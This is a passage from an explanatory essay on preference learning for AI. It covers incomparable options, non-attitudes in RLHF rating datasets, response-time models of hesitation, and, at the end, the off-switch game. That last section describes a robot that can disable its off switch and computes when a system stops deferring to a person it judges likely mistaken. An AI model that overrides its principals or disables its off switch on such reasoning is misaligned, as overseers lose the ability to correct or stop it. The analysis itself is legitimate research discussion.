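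In a later study, *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed and varied the value of the other from question to question. Most participants chose to randomise in most questions, over ranges of value that the abstract calls "very large". Indifference cannot easily explain this, because an indifferent person should stop randomising as soon as one option improves.

None of this shows that people randomise because they cannot rank the options. Agranov and Ortoleva's original design doesn't rule out tastes that change from one moment to the next, and people may invent reasons for their switching afterwards. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that chance variation in people's choices accounted for most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences for only a small share. Some people probably switch on purpose, but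 it is much less clear how often they do so because they cannot compare the options.

Spreading risk is also an odd motive in the care-home case, since the woman's father will end up living in one place. She might instead alternate between yes and no because neither answer alone would accurately describe her view.

### The money-pump objection

Choosing freely between options one cannot rank may lead to losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Raz's example to show how. Suppose a clarinettist cannot rank her career against one in law, and small changes to either career don't make them rankable.

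1. She leaves her orchestra for a legal job slightly worse than one she turned down earlier.
2. She leaves the legal job for a post in a slightly worse orchestra.
3. She pays £500 to get her original post back, because it is better than the one she has.

She is back where she started but £500 poorer, even though each step seemed justified when she took it. Economists often defend completeness by pointing out that people eventually have to choose. This sequence seems to show the danger of choosing without a ranking.

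But the objection is weaker here than it was against the stamp collector, who preferred every trade she made. The clarinettist prefers only the last of her three trades. Her preferences allow the first two but don't require them, so she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up.

Philosophers offer several reasons why she should refuse. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career succeeds only if one sticks to it, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons against constantly switching. Her tastes may also adapt to the career she picks. Broome argues that in choosing law over a good musical post, she has in effect chosen it over worse musical posts too. She may change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice, but it would be puzzling to endorse both choices at once. Chang thinks her commitment to law creates a reason to stay.

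These replies all make the right choice depend on what she chose before. A system that managed her career by looking only at the options now on offer could not guard against the sequence. It would also need a record of what she had turned down and a way to find out whether she had really changed her mind.

### What a "tie" or "cannot compare" answer records

Versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties have long existed. These versions generally make a tie most likely when the two options have equal scores, so a learner that uses one treats an undecided answer as evidence that the options are about equally good. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) allows for other causes of indecision, but its basic notation still records an indecisive answer as equal utility. A developer could therefore add a "cannot compare" button and end up storing the answers as indifference.

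In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) use two imagined runaway-trolley cases to show what this loses. In the first, the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and nobody has any reason to care which. In the second, a person can save either her mother or a thousand strangers. A person may be unable to answer in either case, but she is indifferent in the first and deeply conflicted in the second.

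Simulated people chose among five candidates, each described by five features, as one might choose who should receive a kidney. The learner assumed the logit model and required a choice every time. When the simulated people were undecided, they chose at random, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The table shows how much of the available utility was lost through the learner's decisions.

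| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, which suggests that forced answers are often good enough for routine decisions, but the worst losses are much larger. Both columns measure how well the learner recovered a person's weights, which assumes that everyone has one correct set, even when conflicted. They therefore cannot show what is lost when no such set exists.

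Letting the simulated people report indecision usually helped the learner find the weights with fewer questions. This held even when conflict and indifference were reported with the same button, because an undecided answer gives the learner information that a forced yes or no does not. The advantage disappeared only at the most extreme level of indecision.

A shared button may be enough for estimating weights, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next. If the woman is indifferent, a system can pick either option for her. If she is conflicted, it would do better to look for another option, like the night carer. People may also press the button because the question is unclear or because they cannot see a small difference. Benavoli and colleagues treat this last case separately, since even a person with a single utility can fail to tell two close options apart.

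A developer could follow up by offering the woman a noticeably better version of one option. If she was indifferent or had missed a small difference, she should now be able to choose. If she still can't, the options are more likely to be incomparable for her. But she might be stuck because she has never thought seriously about the question, and neither the button nor the follow-up would reveal that.

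## Answers given without a settled preference

People can answer questions they have never thought about. Suppose a social worker rings the woman in the care-home case before she has considered moving her father and asks whether she would want to. She says yes because it seems the helpful thing to say. A month later someone else asks, and she says no. Neither answer misreports her preference, because she doesn't have one yet.

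### Non-attitudes

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several political issues, their answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion on these issues and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

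People sometimes give answers without a settled preference, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review research on non-attitudes and apply it to RLHF. They note that these answers don't predict what people do or fit with their answers to related questions, and that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change its results greatly.

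A non-attitude is different from noise around a true value, though the two can look alike. Suppose a fifth of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question between two interviews. Perhaps 60 per cent have a firm view and the other 40 per cent in effect toss a coin, or perhaps everybody has a view and misreports it about 11 per cent of the time. Two interviews cannot distinguish these explanations, but four can. Over four interviews, 15 per cent of people would say yes twice and no twice if 40 per cent are tossing coins, compared with 6 per cent if everybody has a view.

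Averaging someone's answers helps only if she has a view. If she has none and answers at random, a logit model will describe her as indifferent. Ghafouri and colleagues let a preference take the value 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that she has no preference, an option the logit model lacks. Her answer then depends on that value and on the conditions in which she is asked.

### Preferences that depend on how somebody asks

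The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. The best-known evidence is a pattern that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of £10 and another a 10 per cent chance of £90. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

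These reversals mostly go in one direction, so they aren't noise. Repeating the questions would make a learner that uses choices more certain that people prefer the safer bet, while a learner that uses prices would become more certain that people prefer the riskier one. The reversals may not be a bias either, because people may have had no ranking of the bets to depart from.

The political scientist John Zaller described a similar pattern in political opinions, in which people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever ones are on their minds. The woman might think of her father's safety after a bad visit and of her promise after a call from her brother. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers can be useful, because someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which developers can reasonably train on. They are concerned about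 answers that have no preference behind them, and about answers that follow the wording of a question or the order of the options.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two sets of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100.

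Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, so in the other 71 pairs, people may have liked one reply more. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved requests that Ghafouri and colleagues thought deserved different scores, for instance because one asked for more graphic detail. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. With the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 55 per cent were inconsistent.

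For a stricter test, the researchers took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the request, reply and model were identical, and sorted them by probable cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
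| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any plausible preference about the exchange, and as a constructed preference when the reply could reasonably seem either good or bad. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the evidence is weak because the content of the exchange was one of the criteria. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a person with no opinion can behave exactly like one whose opinion is very unstable.

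PRISM's layout suggests other explanations. People saw up to four models' replies to their opening message, so someone might give a plain greeting a low score beside warmer ones and a high score beside worse ones. In later turns, they rated two replies from a single model side by side, so some of the 44 cases are probably the same reply shown twice on one screen rather than on different occasions. One person gave 100 and 50 to the same detailed reply about investment tips, which a model is unlikely to have produced in two separate conversations. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

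The sample is small and contains only cases that were already inconsistent, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The criteria would also miss some people with real conflicts. The one case classified as genuine had middling scores that were fairly close together, but someone who was deeply torn might give 10 one day and 90 the next.

Three pairs in PluriHarms make essentially the same request in different words, so they can be used to test the effect of wording. In 16.7 per cent of these comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to constructed preferences. But if wording were the cause, it would usually shift the average score too. The average did shift for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which averaged 79.6 and 64.7. But two questions about finding flaws in software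 averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22 per cent of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences look more like random variation, unless the wording moved people in opposite directions.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes from training data or giving them less weight. To measure the effect of inconsistent raters, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. The half of raters with lower ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. According to the paper, dropping the less consistent half reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests.

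If inconsistent people do judge more mildly, pooled ratings will be too lenient. But the ratio doesn't compare answers to the same question. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary.

Suppose one person scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads her scores similarly on other themes. Her ratio will be close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another person gives all five requests 85 and varies his scores elsewhere. His ratio for privacy is 0, so he counts as highly consistent, although only she distinguished between the requests. People who score a whole theme near 100 also have little room to vary, which could by itself produce a link between consistency and severity.

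The 18.6 per cent figure is hard to reconstruct. The appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11 per cent, and drawing them only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 requests. Together these come to 18.7 per cent, so the published figure may combine them or leave some requests out.

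Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. Without evidence that it does, dropping these raters mostly means adopting the stricter raters' view of harm.

Their proposal to repeat some questions is more convincing. Each annotator would see 5 to 8 per cent of items again, after at least 20 others. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest letting people answer "unsure". Both changes would help identify non-attitudes without anyone having to guess which exchanges people could care about.

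### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) deliberately repeated some questions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given a few facts about each, such as how many years of life the transplant would add and how many dependants the patient had. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make the repetition harder to notice.

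The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. On uncontroversial cases, people chose the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial ones, Boerstler and colleagues report that about 10 to 18 per cent of answers changed, although their averages for individual cases are all between 10 and 14 per cent. An answer counts as changed if it went against the choice that person made more often. On this measure, someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would change about 41 per cent of her answers, so most people were much steadier than that.

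Individuals differed widely from these averages. The larger study had three controversial cases, each shown up to 20 times. In each case, 15 to 23 people always chose the same patient, while eight or nine chose their usual patient less than 70 per cent of the time. Most people choosing at random would fall below 70 per cent, so probably no more than about a quarter of participants did so in any one case. Many of the others clearly favoured one patient but sometimes chose the other.

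Accidental clicks explain little of this. After each choice in the larger study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let participants go back. For every repeated case, they did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Some may have clicked through the window out of habit, but participants probably meant most of the choices they contradicted in another session.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the larger study, people took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice. In one case, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes, since one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features and still got the same answer 99 per cent of the time.

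How close the two patients are in a person's view seems to matter more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. Across the controversial cases, people's answers were more stable when their weights gave the two patients more widely separated scores, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the fitted data included the repeated cases. If a person split her choices on one of those cases, that would tend to pull the two patients' scores together.

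The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible cases, while models of different people, each trained on all of a person's sessions, agreed on about 74 per cent. These figures understate how much more people resemble themselves on another day than they resemble strangers, because the same-person models learned from fewer choices. One session has too few choices to learn a rule exactly, so even models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed with each other only 88 or 89 per cent of the time.

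None of these results shows whether the participants whose answers were less stable had a preference. They may have leaned slightly towards one patient and made errors, been indifferent, or worked out a new answer each time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care about the choice even if the person deciding is indifferent.

### How people reason about the same cases

Some of the same researchers interviewed 20 members of the public about how a hospital should allocate kidneys, asking them to think aloud (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Each interview included two pairs of patients on which many people in the earlier study had changed their answers.

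Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds partway through about whether a feature should matter. One had said that a patient's capacity to work after the transplant was irrelevant, but began to use it as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. A learner would record this change as an inconsistency, although the person had found a reason to care about something they had previously dismissed.

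Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues note that people may fill in missing information with different assumptions at different times. Someone who imagines a patient's dependants as toddlers one day and teenagers the next could reverse her decision without any change in her values. In that case, describing the patients better would help more than asking another round of questions.

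Many participants said that weighing the features best described how they decided, but they could give only relative weights, not exact ones. Several treated features in ways that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One cared whether someone had dependants, but not whether they had one or two.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that some people were inconsistent because they hadn't yet formed stable preferences. The changes of mind support this, but an interview can also shape opinions, since people asked for reasons may adopt whichever ones are easiest to put into words. Only a later interview could show whether the new opinions lasted.

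### What a learner should aim at instead

If no preference exists before the question, more accurate measurement won't find one. A learner then needs a different target.

One option is to learn the judgement a person would reach after deliberation. Keswani and colleagues suggest that discussion could be worthwhile if it gives a better account of people's final preferences. For shared decisions, they point to citizens' assemblies, where selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to agree. Deliberation makes sense when the stakes are high and people haven't yet heard the relevant facts, as in decisions about kidney allocation or a parent's care.

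But deliberation can construct a preference just as a survey question can. If the woman would choose the care home after talking to a doctor first, but would keep her father at home after talking to her brother first, there is no single answer to what she would decide on reflection. A developer could test for this by having similar groups deliberate in different ways. If the groups reached the same conclusion, it would be a reasonable target, but otherwise the result would depend on which procedure the developer chose.

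Another possible target is a range of acceptable answers. This works well for greetings, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rating only as acceptable or not, instead of scoring them out of 100. A model could then use any acceptable greeting, and nobody would have to rate one 10 points above another. A range is less helpful when only one patient can have the kidney. It can rule out bad choices, but someone still has to choose between the remaining patients, who are entitled to a fair method.

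The learner could also record that the person has no preference yet. This is the most accurate description of the woman when the social worker first rings, and it avoids turning a polite yes into evidence that later answers would have to outweigh. Deleting her answer isn't enough, because a reward model will still score both options, as it does when developers delete disputed comparisons. The system has to store, as a fact about her, that she has no preference, along with whatever might change that, such as a visit to the home or a talk with her father.

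Some decisions can't wait for a preference to form, as when a committee has to allocate a donated kidney. For the woman, it seems best to record no preference at first and help her deliberate for as long as the care home will wait. If she still has no preference when time runs out, somebody will have to decide, but the system shouldn't record that decision as what she wanted all along.

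## What hesitation reveals

The woman in the care-home case was slow to answer all ten times, and none of the learners described so far uses that fact. The easiest form of hesitation to measure is response time, the interval between seeing a question and answering it. Psychologists have found that people tend to answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, so several research teams have added response times to preference learning to find out how much people prefer what they choose.

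The strength of a preference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compare a risky action, which usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic, with a safe one that is always mediocre. Someone who only slightly prefers the good outcome to the mediocre one should probably choose the safe action, while someone who strongly prefers it might reasonably take the risk. A single yes-or-no answer does not show how strong the person's preference is.

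### The drift-diffusion model

Most of these teams use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. It treats a decision as a build-up of evidence:

1. The person takes in the question. This takes some time, called non-decision time, which has nothing to do with her preference.
2. Her evidence starts at zero and moves at random, up towards yes or down towards no.
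3. It also drifts steadily towards the option she prefers, at a speed equal to the utility gap, u.
4. She says yes when the evidence reaches a threshold, a, and no when it reaches −a.

A strong preference carries the evidence to the threshold quickly, and nearly always on the same side. With a weak preference, the evidence wanders for longer and may end up on either side. The threshold represents caution. Raising it makes a person slower but more consistent, because random movements are then less likely to decide the answer. The formulas are

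P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the logit model with every utility multiplied by 2a, so anyone who ignores time is using the logit model. The gap of 0.41 fitted to the woman's answers is her value of 2au.

If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the average answer is tanh(au). Dividing this by the average decision time gives

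average answer / average decision time = u/a

With a threshold of 1, the utility gap is therefore the average answer divided by the average time. Someone who says yes 60 per cent of the time has an average answer of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The formulas give a utility gap of 0.20 and an average time of 0.99 units. Someone who says yes 95 per cent of the time has an average answer of 0.9, a utility gap of 1.47 and an average time of 0.61 units.

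A second person might also say yes 60 per cent of the time but average 3.95 units, four times as long. Her split fixes au at 0.20, as before. For a given split, the average time grows with the square of the threshold, so her threshold must be 2 and her utility gap 0.10. She is slower both because she is more cautious and because the options are closer for her. A learner that assumed a threshold of 1 would divide 0.2 by 3.95 and estimate her gap at 0.05, half its true size.

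This error is harmless when a learner ranks one person's options and her threshold never changes, because dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change the ranking. It matters when a learner compares people, or compares questions that one person answers with different amounts of care.

### Times help most when people hardly hesitate

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that how much a learner gains from response times depends on how strong the preference is. The table applies the paper's large-sample formulas to people with a threshold of 1. The last column shows how many timed answers would estimate the utility gap as precisely as 100 untimed ones.

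| Split of answers | Utility gap | Average decision time | Timed answers equal to 100 untimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 97 |
| 75/25 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 82 |
| 95/5 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 31 |
| 99/1 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 9 |

Their example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A customer who would skip one product 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time will probably skip both on every visit, so her choices hardly distinguish them. But she takes about 0.43 units of time to skip the first and 0.29 to skip the second.

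The woman's answers are near the other end of the table. Timing them would reduce the number of answers a learner needs by only about 3%, because her slowness suggests that the gap is small, as her six-to-four split already did. Response times therefore add a lot of information about people who answer promptly and very little about people who are torn.

### Gains in simulation

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a learner that has to find a person's favourite option within a limited number of seconds. They started with three sets of real choices, in which 42 people chose between food gambles, 31 said yes or no to snacks, and 39 chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then used it to simulate new answers and response times.

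In all three sets, the learner that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than one that used only choices. It also beat a learner that deliberately asked about close pairs. Those pairs are the most informative for a learner without response times, but people take longest over them, so fewer questions fit in the time available. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment cannot show that real people's response times would help as much.

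*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapted the idea to existing data and to reward functions represented by neural networks. In such data, people usually answer each question only once, so the learner has to estimate how long that question takes on average. The learner divides by this estimate to calculate the utility gap, so an estimate that is 25 per cent too long makes the gap 20 per cent too small.

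Their method starts with a rough estimate of the gap, which might come from choices alone, and uses it to correct for the difference between the actual and estimated times. If the rough gap is 10 per cent too small and the estimated time is again 25 per cent too long, the corrected gap is only 2 per cent too small. The two errors multiply, so the result can be accurate even when neither starting estimate is very good.

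Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, when utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, the error in estimating it from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, because large gaps in utility make nearly every choice predictable. The error grows far more slowly when response times are included. On Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of images generated from text descriptions, their method estimated utilities more accurately than one that used only choices. But an existing scoring model supplied the true utilities, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times, so the test used no data on human hesitation.

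### Recorded times on real annotations

Kaufmann and colleagues assume much less about how people decide. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of each annotator's response times. It trains a reward model to score the preferred reply higher in every comparison, with a gap that tends to be larger when the annotator answered faster. If an annotator chose between one pair of replies in 1.2 seconds and another pair in 2.3, the first pair should get the larger gap, but nobody has to specify how much larger. For a group with only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary logit fit.

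In simulations with 50 comparisons, ResponseRank predicted 78 to 82 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 76 to 78 per cent for a model that used choices alone. It matched the choice-only model's accuracy with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The gain in accuracy was smallest, at 1.4 percentage points, when the drift-diffusion model generated the response times, because times from that model vary widely by chance. When the simulated annotators worked at different speeds and the method sorted all their answers together, accuracy fell to between 70 and 73 per cent, which was worse than ignoring response times.

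The researchers then used real annotators' times from MultiPref, the dataset in which several people compared the same chatbot replies. They ranked speed separately for each annotator and for texts of similar length. The table shows how well the resulting reward models did on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

| Information added to the choices | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
| Recorded annotation time | 47.2% |
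| A random order | 47.7% |
| The annotator's own label, slight or clear preference | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Adding real response times worked no better than adding random numbers, and both did worse than adding nothing. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, however, the version with response times beat the choice-only model, by 72.4 per cent to 70.9. A version with a random order reached 72.2 per cent, so any benefit there seems to come from how the method trains a model, not from the times.

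Kaufmann and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. MultiPref's recorded times include the time annotators spent judging how helpful, truthful and harmless the replies were, rating the strength of their preference and justifying it. Decision times may therefore still be useful for judging text, but a developer cannot treat whatever times a dataset contains as a measure of how strong people's preferences are. The one large gain came from agreement between annotators, which requires several people to judge each pair and does not measure how torn any one of them was.

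### Averaging people who differ

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to recover the average of labellers' utilities when the labellers are anonymous, have different preferences and may each answer only once. Choices alone are not enough to recover this average, since standard preference learning tends towards a Borda count.

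In an earlier example, 60 per cent of people preferred A by 1 unit and 40 per cent preferred B by 10, and a model fitted to their choices greatly understated B's average lead. The drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same choice probabilities as before. If those people follow it, B's supporters answer more than four times as fast as A's, so their response times contain the information about strength of preference that is missing from their choices.

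Echenique and colleagues multiply each answer, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took. They prove that if everyone has the same known threshold, exactly one smooth weighting makes the average of these products equal the average utility gap, however much people differ. When the threshold is unknown, they estimate it from how rare very fast answers are. For a threshold of 1, their formula gives these weights:

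| Decision time | Weight of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Someone who takes two units of time to choose has almost no influence on the result. That is correct if slowness means she hardly cares which option wins, but it would be a serious error if she was slow because she cared a great deal.

They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted a set of preferences to each person's choices, and the learner had to recover the average of these 98 sets from at most 5,000 choices, without knowing who had made them. When the learner also had response times, the similarity between its estimate and the average reached about 0.998, where 1 means that both give the same relative importance to money and delay. With choices alone, the similarity levelled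 off at 0.993 or 0.994.

This is the only one of the four studies in which real response times improved the result. The improvement is small because choices alone already came very close. The task also suits the method unusually well, because every question has the same short format and only the amount and the delay change.

The assumption of a shared threshold is harder to accept. In the food-gamble data, Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted thresholds from 0.715 to 2.467. At an exact tie, the average decision time is the threshold squared, so the most cautious participant would take about twelve times as long as the least cautious. If we assumed a shared threshold, that caution would look like indifference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary and discuss adjustments for it. They also point out that the usual method, fitting one logit model to everybody, makes an equivalent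 assumption, so theirs is no worse in this respect.

### Other reasons for being slow

Closeness and caution are the only causes of slow decisions in the basic model. Real people are slow for several others.

Response times include non-decision time, which is time spent on things other than choosing, most obviously reading. For the snack and food choices, it averaged under a second, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring it made little difference. But they assumed that it was the same for all of one person's questions. Two chatbot replies of 300 words each take roughly two and a half minutes to read, so differences in text length could easily obscure a few seconds spent weighing them up. Sawarni and colleagues accept that non-decision time may depend on the text.

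Distraction has a similar effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that the attention of paid online workers varies, and suggest tracking their eyes to filter out unreliable answers. Unfamiliarity is harder to filter out, because an unfamiliar question can hold someone's full attention. A person who has never thought about care homes may need ten minutes to work out what one involves, but then have a strong preference.

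The moral weight of a decision could mislead a learner more badly. The woman could reasonably demand more evidence before deciding where her father lives than before choosing curtains for his room, which in the model means a higher threshold. Suppose she chooses blue curtains 60 per cent of the time with a threshold of 1, and says yes to a later version of the care-home question 95 per cent of the time with a threshold of 3.

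| Question | Average answer | Average time | Estimate if the threshold is always 1 | True utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtains | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Care home | 0.9 | 5.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

A learner that assumed one threshold would infer that she cares less about the care home than about the curtains. It would have put the two in the right order if it had ignored how long she took to decide.

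The drift-diffusion model cannot represent reluctance to choose, because the evidence always reaches one of the two thresholds eventually. The woman may know that the care home is better and still put off saying so, because saying it means breaking her promise. Someone fitting the model would attribute the delay to a weak preference or to caution, and it might be neither. Like the logit model, the drift-diffusion model cannot distinguish indifference from conflict, because the drift is zero in both cases.

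The basic model also predicts that a person takes the same time on average to answer a particular question, whichever answer she gives, but people in the kidney study were slower when they went against their usual choice. More elaborate versions allow for such differences by letting the drift or the starting point vary from one occasion to the next. However, these versions have more parameters, and a learner that has only one answer from each person has little data for estimating them.

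### Measuring hesitation and respecting it

All four teams use response times to fit a utility function more accurately. A long pause makes the fitted difference in utility between the options smaller. In none of their methods does it lead a system to ask a question, look for another option or leave the decision alone.

If the gap in utility is small, choosing the wrong option loses little. A system that consults people only when a mistake would lose a lot of utility will then have little reason to consult the woman, and the longer she agonises, the less reason it will have. This may be the opposite of what a hesitant person would want.

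More accurate estimates are still useful because they let a learner ask fewer questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that using response times could reduce mental effort and make systems easier to use for people with disabilities. Most people who hesitate over snacks probably like the options about equally, and they would find it tiresome if a shop treated every pause as a sign of moral conflict.

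A learner could also look for pauses that the closeness of the options cannot explain. With a threshold of 1, the average decision time never exceeds 1 unit, even when the options are exactly tied. If the woman's everyday answers fit a threshold of 1 and her care-home answers average 4 units, something other than closeness is slowing her down. Ten answers averaging 4 units would be strong evidence of this, but one slow answer would be weak evidence, since about 11 per cent of answers to an exactly tied question take more than twice the average. The learner still could not tell moral weight from unfamiliarity or reluctance, but it would have a reason to ask her.

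### The privacy cost of timing people

Sawarni and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues both describe response times as essentially free to collect, meaning free for whoever collects them. People have much less control over how long they pause than over what they answer, and a pause can reveal doubts they would rather keep to themselves. The woman might not want her father to learn how long she hesitated before saying he could stay at home.

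Hesitation also shows when pressure will work best. In the model, an extra push worth 0.2 units raises an evenly divided person's chance of saying yes from 50 to 60 per cent, but it raises a 95 per cent chance by less than two percentage points. A care-home company that recorded the woman's pauses could save its discounts and phone calls for the evenings when she seemed least sure.

Li, Zhang and colleagues list privacy, manipulation and bias against slow responders among the risks, and say that businesses should always get consent before recording response times. The risk to privacy depends partly on the method, because allowing for differences in caution tends to require more information about each person. The method of Echenique and colleagues needs no names or user histories, but it assumes that everyone is equally cautious. ResponseRank needs a record of which answers came from the same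 annotator, and a learner that compared the woman's pauses with her usual speed would need a record of her other decisions.

Asking labellers for consent to use their response times could also change what those times mean. Under the weights in the table above, a labeller who answers in a quarter of a time unit instead of a whole one has about nineteen times as much influence. Anyone who knew this and wanted their view to count would have good reason to answer quickly.

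## Whether a system should defer to a person it thinks is mistaken

Suppose an assistant that manages the woman's affairs can accept a room in the care home on her behalf now, let the offer lapse, or ask her. The assistant defers if it leaves the decision to her instead of acting on its own estimate of what she wants. The choice is hardest when the assistant expects her to give the wrong answer.

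### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice of whether to defer as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what an action is worth to her. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

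Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the room is worth +1 to the woman and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −1. Accepting the room now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she never errs, she will approve the room when it is good for her and refuse it when it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Waiting for her answer is therefore worth 0.4 more than accepting now.

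Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a faultless person to decide than by acting on its own. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, however confident it is.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Asking her is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, so the system stops deferring once it estimates that e is above 0.4, and a more confident system stops at a lower e.

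| System's confidence that the action is right | Value of acting now | Value of asking a faultless person | Stops deferring when e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the system defers if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

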